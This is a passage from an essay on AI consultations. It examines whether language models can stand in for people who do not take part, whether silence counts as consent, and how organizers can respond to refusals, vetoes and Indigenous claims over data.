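Accuracy also falls when people have more options. Majumdar and colleagues used models in place of individual voters, and by their measure the models matched people's choices 84.5% of the time in US national elections. For the Swiss town's budget vote, which had 33 projects, the match was about 6%. The collective results were much closer to the real ones than the individual votes were, particularly under the method of equal shares. A vote on 275 statements about AI would be more like the Swiss vote than an American election.

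*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that models could produce unbiased estimates for a population but predicted individuals' answers poorly, because they could not distinguish people with identical demographic profiles. For example, two nurses of the same age, income and region might ignore the invitation for different reasons, one because she is working nights and the other because she thinks the company has no business asking. A model given only their demographics will predict the same answers for both.

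### When people's opinions keep them away

Researchers can simulate this problem by hiding answers they already have. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues did this in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026). Their main test used 140 questions from American surveys. For each question, they took 500 people, hid half of the answers and used various methods to fill them in. They then used the completed data to estimate how strongly the opinion was associated with political ideology, along with a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the correct value 95% of the time.

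| What decided which answers were hidden | Standard statistical method | Language model shown 100 similar people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 96% | 91% |
| Political ideology, which the researchers knew for everyone | 95% | 88% |
| The hidden answer itself | 88% | 88% |

The statistical method worked as expected when the missing-at-random assumption held, and became less reliable when it didn't. The language model was no better in either case. Its reliability also varied with the subject, and was lowest on surveys about race and about gender and leadership. This was a relatively easy test because everyone had answered the demographic questions, whereas people who ignore an invitation leave no such information.

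When people's views affected whether they responded, every method that learned from the observed answers reproduced their skew. If critics of a rule are more likely to be absent, a model trained on the remaining answers will predict too few critics. Models given no example answers came closest to the true spread of answers because they had no skewed sample to copy, but their confidence intervals were among the least reliable. They also have their own biases. In the German voting study, GPT-4o, given only people's profiles, exaggerated support for parties at the extremes and rarely predicted that someone had not voted.

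A more cautious approach combines predictions with estimates of each person's chance of responding. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) tested one such method in simulations. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time when the models of who responds and what people think were both correct, but only 0.35% of the time when both were wrong. An organizer facing a protest could easily get both wrong, because it doesn't know who objects or what they think. The method gives no estimate if anyone's estimated chance of responding is below one in 1,000. That rule is sensible, but a chance estimated from demographics may not reveal that a particular person would never respond.

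None of these tests included people who had refused to take part. Their "absent" people were survey respondents or volunteers whose answers the researchers had hidden, and the "abstainers" in the study by Majumdar and colleagues had all taken part in the Swiss town's consultation. Researchers could run a better test by recording a model's predictions for people who decline an invitation, then comparing those predictions with what the decliners say in interviews like the ones Jacquet conducted in Belgium. This test would still miss people who also refuse the interview.

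### Is a rough estimate better than none?

The best argument for predicting absent people's views is that reporting the participants' average as the public's opinion already assumes that everyone else agrees with them, so a model only has to be more accurate than that assumption.

In the earlier example, 25% of people respond, and support is 80% among them and 60% among the rest, so reporting 80% is 15 points too high. If a model predicts that 70% of the missing people favor the rule, the combined estimate is 72.5%, which halves the error. The combined estimate would be more accurate than ignoring the missing people as long as the model's prediction was less than 20 points off in either direction, that is, between 40% and 80%.

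However, an organizer can't tell whether the prediction is inside that range. A model fine-tuned on participants will tend to predict a figure near 80%, which adds little information but makes it look as if everyone was heard. A model that relies on its general training can depart further from the participants' figure, which may make its prediction more or less accurate. Its training text also underrepresents people who write very little online. Gudiño-Rosero gives the example of remote indigenous communities without internet access.

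Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that language models may be more useful for exploring how absent people could differ than for producing the main estimate. An organizer might report 80% support among participants, then show what the total would be if support among absent people matched a model's prediction, or if it were 20 points lower than predicted. Readers could then see how much the total depends on the assumption about absent people.

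Real answers can also correct a model's mistakes, up to a point. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the formula

estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (real answer − prediction) among respondents

If a model predicts 70% support across the population, but its predictions for the respondents are 8 points too high on average, the corrected estimate is 62%. Across 83 questions from two large American surveys, this method improved the precision of averages as much as interviewing about 7% to 12% more people would have. Those gains came from statistical models trained on real answers. Language models added less than 3%, though they could be useful for a new question. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a statistical model trained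 on roughly 1,000 people.

But the correction comes entirely from people who responded. If the model's estimates are 8 points too high for them and 30 points too high for those who refused, subtracting 8 still leaves a 22-point error for those who refused. Wei and Zhu say the method doesn't by itself correct for nonresponse, and they oppose using predictions in place of surveys.

Using AI to estimate missing views may also discourage some people from taking part. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, asked 1,201 people in Germany whether they would join a survey panel in which AI might help them answer or answer for them. 69% said they probably would, compared with 83% for an ordinary panel. Those who probably wouldn't had a more negative view of AI, averaging 3.13 on an attitude scale against 3.63 for the rest. These were stated intentions from people who already take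 online surveys for money, so the gap could be wider among the general public. In a consultation about how AI should behave, the method could drive away the critics whose views it is supposed to recover. Romberg and colleagues consider at least some real answers from underrepresented groups indispensable, and hope that savings elsewhere will help pay for collecting them.

### People who could not come and people who would not

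An estimate can help a person who wanted to take part but couldn't. Suppose a Chilean would have ranked a chatbot's replies but reads no English. A decent prediction of how Spanish speakers in Chile would rank them brings the result closer to what it would have been if the prompts and replies had been translated. Translation would be better, because the person could then correct a wrong guess, but the prediction at least serves the purpose for which they wanted to take part.

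Even a perfect prediction of how a protester would have answered leaves out her protest. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a woman who boycotted a company's consultation would prefer rule A to rule B. Counting her as a supporter of rule A makes the consultation look more representative, although she stayed out so that it would not have her support. She objected to the company holding the vote, and the estimate replaces that objection with an answer to a question she declined to answer.

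Majumdar and colleagues make a similar distinction. They propose stand-ins for people who intend to vote but face obstacles, and say that a stand-in would not be relevant, or perhaps even wanted, for deliberate abstainers. But their own categories show that the two are hard to separate. One of their three groups is people who distrust institutions, some of whom may doubt that voting is worth the effort while others boycott the vote on principle.

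An organizer can at least leave known refusers out of its estimate. If it invites 1,000 people, and 250 answer, 50 write back to object and 700 don't reply, it can estimate the views of the 700 and report the 50 as refusals. Some of the 700 will also have objected without saying so, but the estimate will still assign them a view on the rule.

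## What is owed to people who stayed out?

An organizer can leave known refusers out of an estimate, but the finished rule still applies to them. It also applies to people who never heard about the consultation, some of whom will encounter the chatbot at work or at a clinic without having chosen it. Philosophers have for centuries criticized the claim by governments that citizens who say nothing have accepted their rule. An organizer would be making a similar claim by treating everyone who said nothing as having accepted the result, however convenient that would be.

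### When silence is consent

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people come under a government's authority only by consenting. Few people say that they consent, so Locke counted some ordinary behavior as *tacit consent*. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or even travels on its roads agrees to obey its laws while doing so. Miller, in *Consent*, quotes David Hume's reply about a poor worker who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume compared this worker to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man stays aboard because he would drown if he left, so his staying doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

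Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, rejects Locke's version but accepts that silence is sometimes consent. In his example, a chairman ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed and must turn up on Tuesday. Simmons lists five conditions for silence to count:

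1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for the person.

The first three conditions rule out people who are silent because they misunderstood what was happening. The fourth would fail if members could object only by doing a back handspring, and the fifth would fail if the chairman had objectors thrown in prison. Ordinary awkwardness does not invalidate consent, so a member who keeps quiet for fear of losing a lift to the station has still consented. Locke's traveler fails the first condition, because nobody told him that using the road would commit him to anything.

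Suppose a company surveys 1,000 people about how its chatbot should answer medical questions and adopts the most popular rule. Almost everyone the rule affects fails the first three conditions, because they never heard of the survey. People who ignored the invitation meet the conditions only slightly better. Anthropic's 2023 invitation asked for help in picking rules, and someone who ignores a request for help hasn't agreed to whatever the helpers decide. Objecting wasn't easy either, because people had to pass screening questions and usually cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. Such a survey clearly meets only the fifth condition.

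A company could write a notice that meets all five. The notice would have to tell each account holder about the proposed rule, explain that silence will count as agreement, allow perhaps a month to object, provide a one-click way to do so and promise that nobody will lose their account for objecting. Even then, silence would count only for people who had read the notice, and many would not have read it. It would not count for a patient whose clinic uses the chatbot, since the patient has no account.

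Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, thinks Simmons is too strict about awareness. If a board member was daydreaming when the chairman asked for objections, the others could reasonably tell this member, "If you did not object, you consented." Edward suggests that the test is whether the person is responsible for their silence, as the daydreamer is. A company might say the same of someone who deletes its notice unread, but the daydreamer took on a duty to pay attention at meetings by joining the board, whereas members of the public have no duty to read an AI company's email. Edward also leaves open the possibility that nobody can come under a government's authority by accident, even if they can accidentally agree to a meeting.

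Other philosophers have defended weaker forms of tacit consent. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) treats it as a reasonable presumption that evidence can overturn. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defines it as the absence of active dissent, instead of inferring it from residence. Both versions are more favorable to organizers than Simmons's, but they make it more important to record objections. An organizer who relies on the absence of dissent can't leave an open letter of refusal out of its report, as the Canadian government did.

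A better argument for holding abstainers to the result comes from elections. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that a democratic process authorizes those in power on behalf of everyone who could have taken part, including people who chose not to. That is why a government can tax people who didn't vote. But nearly every adult can vote, and voters can remove a government. A company that invites a few thousand people to advise it leaves out everyone else and gives those it invites no power to remove its leaders. It therefore can't hold people who stayed away to the result as a government can hold non-voters.

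### What leaving can achieve

Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice suggests another defense of the company. The argument is that anyone who dislikes the rules can exit by using a different chatbot, so those who stay must find the rules acceptable. Lazar gives three reasons to doubt this.

If everyone else keeps using a system, someone who leaves loses its benefits but still lives with its effects on work, politics and public debate. Staying may therefore show only that a person prefers some benefit to none.

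Being free to leave also requires a decent alternative. In Lazar's words, "a choice between awful regimes cannot confer authority on either." If one company governs its chatbot responsibly, a careless competitor still shouldn't be able to claim authority over its own users merely because they could have switched. The careless company would be benefiting from the responsible company's work without contributing to it.

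Lazar's last objection is that "take it or leave it" is a poor way for equals to settle shared rules, even when leaving is easy. Customers who can only leave have no part in writing the rules. In *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1991) considered reforms that would give citizens a real chance to consent to their government. He rejected the most obvious one, "consent or leave", as coercive. Requiring users to accept a new specification or close their accounts is a milder version of the same choice. How coercive it is depends on what they would lose by closing the account.

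Many people affected by an AI system don't use it, so they can't escape its effects by quitting. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. In one example, a social network's recommendation system keeps users engaged, as its operator wants, but makes politics more polarized. That polarization also affects people who never joined the network. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that algorithms are now so widespread that people can't opt out of them without extreme sacrifice.

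Organizations can create an exit for people who otherwise have none. When an employer screens applications with AI, an applicant can normally avoid the system only by giving up on the job. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes two alternatives in Hirschman's terms. An opt-out, which sends the application to a human from the start, is a form of exit, while an appeal against the AI's decision is a form of voice. Both protect applicants who were never asked about the rules, though they don't let applicants influence the rules for everyone.

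People who can't leave often complain instead. Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people with limited exits have more reason to organize, so power doesn't come only from being able to leave easily. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model some ChatGPT users had become attached to. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that protesters felt unable to go elsewhere because they depended on ChatGPT for work or study and believed their companion existed only there. They demanded the model back, and OpenAI restored it to paying users within days.

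People with good alternatives may leave without complaining, so an organizer who hears no complaints should also check how many users have left. Lazar thinks silence is some evidence of endorsement when people can resist a decision without much personal sacrifice and choose not to. An organizer therefore has to make objecting easy before treating silence as evidence of endorsement.

### Should a refusal be a veto?

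If silence isn't consent, a company may seem to need everyone's agreement, and anyone who refuses should perhaps be able to stop a rule. The case for some kind of veto is strongest when one group bears the harm and another gets the benefit. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that AI developers produce plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments, but nobody has the formal authority to block a harmful use. It recommends giving institutions a legally protected veto over the transfer and deployment of AI when there is a credible risk, such as military misuse. The veto would not cover research or publication.

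Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes something similar on a smaller scale. A city that adopts an AI planning tool, for example, could give representatives of a community "capability vouchers" that let them pause or restrict a particular function of the tool. The vouchers would apply only within the organization that had agreed to them. Both proposals give a veto to a body with defined powers, and neither would let an individual who declined a survey block the result.

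A broader veto would strongly favor whatever rule is already in place. Suppose 100 groups can each block a new rule, and each has a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. Most proposals would fail even though, on average, 98 of the 100 groups had no objection.

The existing rule is not neutral either. A chatbot has to do something when a user asks about a drug dose, so blocking a new rule keeps the current behavior, which company staff chose. One person's veto would then preserve answers that someone else thinks are dangerous. A veto over releasing a product works differently, because blocking the release means nobody uses the product. An organizer should therefore ask what would happen after a veto before giving anyone the power to cast one.

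A veto also gives small groups power over everyone else. Locke warned in the *Second Treatise of Government* that a community whose majority can't bind the rest will soon fall apart. Poland's parliament nearly did under the *liberum veto*, which let a single deputy end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use it, and only one session passed any laws during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763. An AI company's competitors, or the company itself, could likewise find one willing group to block a rule they disliked.

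These objections are much weaker against a veto that covers only the objector's own interests. A person who refuses to let a company train on their medical records leaves everyone else free to contribute theirs, while someone who blocks all medical chatbots decides for millions of others. In between, it seems reasonable to require a stronger justification the more people a veto affects without their agreement.

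### Indigenous consent and control of data

Indigenous peoples have a distinctive claim because they object as self-governing peoples, not simply as a minority with strong views. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) tells states to consult them through their own representative institutions to obtain their *free, prior and informed consent* before adopting laws or policies that may affect them. Consent is free if nobody coerced it, prior if it came before the decision, and informed if the people knew what they were agreeing to. A Mohawk panel member who fills in an AI survey therefore gives a personal opinion, which can't substitute for the consent of the Mohawk nation.

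Governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about whether the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives those peoples a veto over measures that affect them. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that the declaration does not create a general veto, but makes consent the aim of consultation. When a measure would have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or territories, he saw a strong presumption that it should not go ahead without their consent. The declaration requires consent outright for moving people off their land or storing hazardous waste there. Some Indigenous advocates consider Anaya's reading too weak, since a right to consent means little if a state can proceed after a people refuses.

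In AI, this applies most clearly to data. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) to assert authority over information about their communities. In their open letter, BCCLA and its co-signatories accuse AI developers of taking traditional knowledge as training data and stripping it of its history and context. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected more than 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers, then declined to hand the recordings to outside companies. It used them to build its own speech-recognition tools and wrote a license that lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori.

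A veto fits this case well, because Te Hiku Media controlled only what its own community had contributed. Using the veto may hurt the community, though, if a company responds by supporting the language badly or not at all. Communities will also find it hard to regain control of their data once a model has trained on it. A community's institutions may not speak for all its members, just as a union's leaders may not.

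Rules for a general-purpose chatbot are harder to classify. A rule about whether the chatbot should describe a sacred ceremony affects one people far more than anyone else, so Anaya's presumption seems a sensible guide. But a rule about warnings on medical advice affects that people in much the same way as everyone else, and a nation that blocked it would be deciding for the rest of the world. The nation could still expect the company to consult it as a government. The declaration is addressed to states, so following it is voluntary for a company unless national law requires it.

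### What a refusal shows about fairness

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into AI. He thinks people disagree too deeply for that, and that a developer that imposed its own answer would be dominating everyone else. The principles might come from values many traditions already share (such as human rights), from voting, or from asking what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they don't know their own position in society.

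On this view, a refusal is evidence that the process may have been unfair, but it isn't proof. People who expect to lose a fair vote have a motive to call it rigged. An unfair process can also attract many willing participants, especially if it pays well. So an organizer has to look at the reasons people give.

An organizer can use the veil of ignorance to judge whether an objection identifies a real flaw. The Canadian groups complained that 30 days was too short. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a large company with policy staff or a women's shelter with none would probably want longer, so the complaint identifies a real flaw. If a group demanded half the seats on an advisory panel for its own members, people who didn't know which group they would belong to would have no reason to agree. The pattern of refusals can help too. If many disability groups decline an exercise that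 most other groups accept, the organizer should check for an obstacle before assuming that they dislike AI.

Some people still refuse to take part when the organizer has made the process as fair as it can, because they deny that the company should be deciding at all. Lazar points out that aligning AI with good values doesn't settle who has the right to choose them. Gabriel's approach helps in choosing between principles, but somebody still has to run the process, and these objectors want it to be someone other than the company.

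### Practical responses and their costs

The Global Assembly, a 2021 citizens' panel on climate change, paid its 100 members from around the world and provided local hosts who helped with internet access and translation. Such support requires local helpers wherever members live. Mushkani warns that payment can pressure people who need the money and attract others who game the system. AI translation would be cheaper, but it may put off some of the people it is meant to help. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), respondents were less willing to join a discussion that used AI than one run by humans. Critics of AI should at least have the option of a human translator.

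**Letting people reject the options.** The comparison site Arena has offered a "both are bad" button. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), shows how much a forced choice can hide. At a workshop in Montreal, residents compared images of public spaces from a standard AI model with images from a version trained on local people's preferences. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favored the trained version, 300 favored the standard one, and 1,100 were neutral. Without the neutral answers, the trained version would have won 70% of the judgments instead of a third. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a sign that the question needs more discussion. But they gave the developers no preference to train on, so the developers would need to collect more than twice as many judgments to get the same amount of training data.

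"Do not build this" is a much bigger option to offer. Suresh and colleagues note that people who help write rules for large models have little say in whether a company develops the model at all. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how organizations abandon harmful systems, usually after pressure from below, though leaders still have to make the decision. In 2019 the police-equipment company Axon accepted its ethics board's advice not to put face-matching technology on body cameras. Three years later the board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones carrying Tasers. Axon announced plans for such drones anyway, nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. In December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The board's advice had delayed the technology by six years, but Axon remained free to reverse its decision.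 A company that offers this option should say in advance what it will do if most people choose it, because ignoring their answer would give objectors a new grievance.

**Recording refusals.** Interviewers for the European Social Survey use contact forms to record the reasons people give for refusing. An AI organizer could do the same and publish the reasons beside the result. Mushkani's proposed "participation ledger" would go further by permanently recording who took part, on what terms, and how the organizer dealt with gaps in representation. The main risk is to privacy. Not everyone who objects to an AI company would want it to keep their name on a list, so the company should publish counts and reasons without names. Some people will also refuse to give a reason, and the record has to allow for that.

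**Publishing participation rates.** The Pew Research Center, which surveys Americans through an online panel, reports a cumulative response rate, typically only 3% or 4%, that takes account of everyone who declined at an earlier stage. Publishing such a figure takes almost no work, but critics can use it to dismiss a fairly accurate result, and an organizer may try to raise it by pestering people who have already said no. The figure is more useful with separate counts of people who refused, people who never replied and people whom the organizer screened out.

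An AI company could accept surveys run by its critics and publish them next to its own. The UN committee that monitors women's rights does something similar when it reads "shadow reports" from civil society groups alongside each government's account. Staff would have to read and check these submissions, some of which will come from small groups with an obvious slant. The company should also ask whether the critics accept being counted as participants, since some will have run their own process precisely to avoid that.

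A company that has consulted only American adults could apply the resulting rule only in the United States. Suresh and colleagues recommend limiting participation by subject instead. People in a field such as clinical care or journalism would develop shared standards for it, and the communities a tool affects would help decide how to use it. This gives people more influence over something they know about. But developers would have to test different rules in different places, and this approach doesn't change the underlying model or any biases it passes on.

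A rule can also be provisional. Mushkani's thesis proposes sunset clauses, under which a city would have to renew its approval of an AI system or stop using it. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution, but a plan to revise is weaker than an expiry date because the old text stays in force until someone changes it. However, users and businesses can't rely for long on a rule that expires.

**Reopening the process.** In 2023, the US Copyright Office gave the public 12 more days to comment on AI and copyright. A longer delay or a second round is harder to arrange. Either is unfair to people who met the original deadline unless they can revise their answers, and groups may learn to hold out for concessions. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without visible results can cause "participation fatigue". An organizer can limit these problems by stating at the start what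 would justify reopening, such as a faulty translation or a request from a certain number of affected groups. If the organizer then fixes what the refusers complained about, it should invite them again, because they have no reason to keep checking for changes.

An organizer with a small budget should start by publishing the counts and reasons for absence, which would let others judge whether the more expensive measures are necessary. The right response also depends on why people are missing. "Unknown" will usually be the largest group in the table, and the organizer should not move people from it to other rows without evidence.

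| Cause of absence | What the organizer may infer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Not reached | Nothing about the person's views | Use other ways of inviting people, or narrow the claim about whom the result represents |
| Could not take part | A barrier kept the person out; they may care a great deal | Translate, pay, offer other times or formats, and invite them again |
| Indifferent | This question did not seem worth the effort; others might | Accept the absence, but provide an easy way to object later |
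| Deferring to others | Trust in someone else's knowledge, though perhaps not in their values | Say who will decide, and separate questions of fact from questions of value |
| Refusing | An objection to the questions, the organizer, the use of the answers or the technology; no vote for or against the rule | Record the reason, answer any demands, and invite the person back if something changes |
| Unknown | Only that no answer arrived | Report the number, show how far these people could shift the result, and ask a random sample of them why they stayed out |
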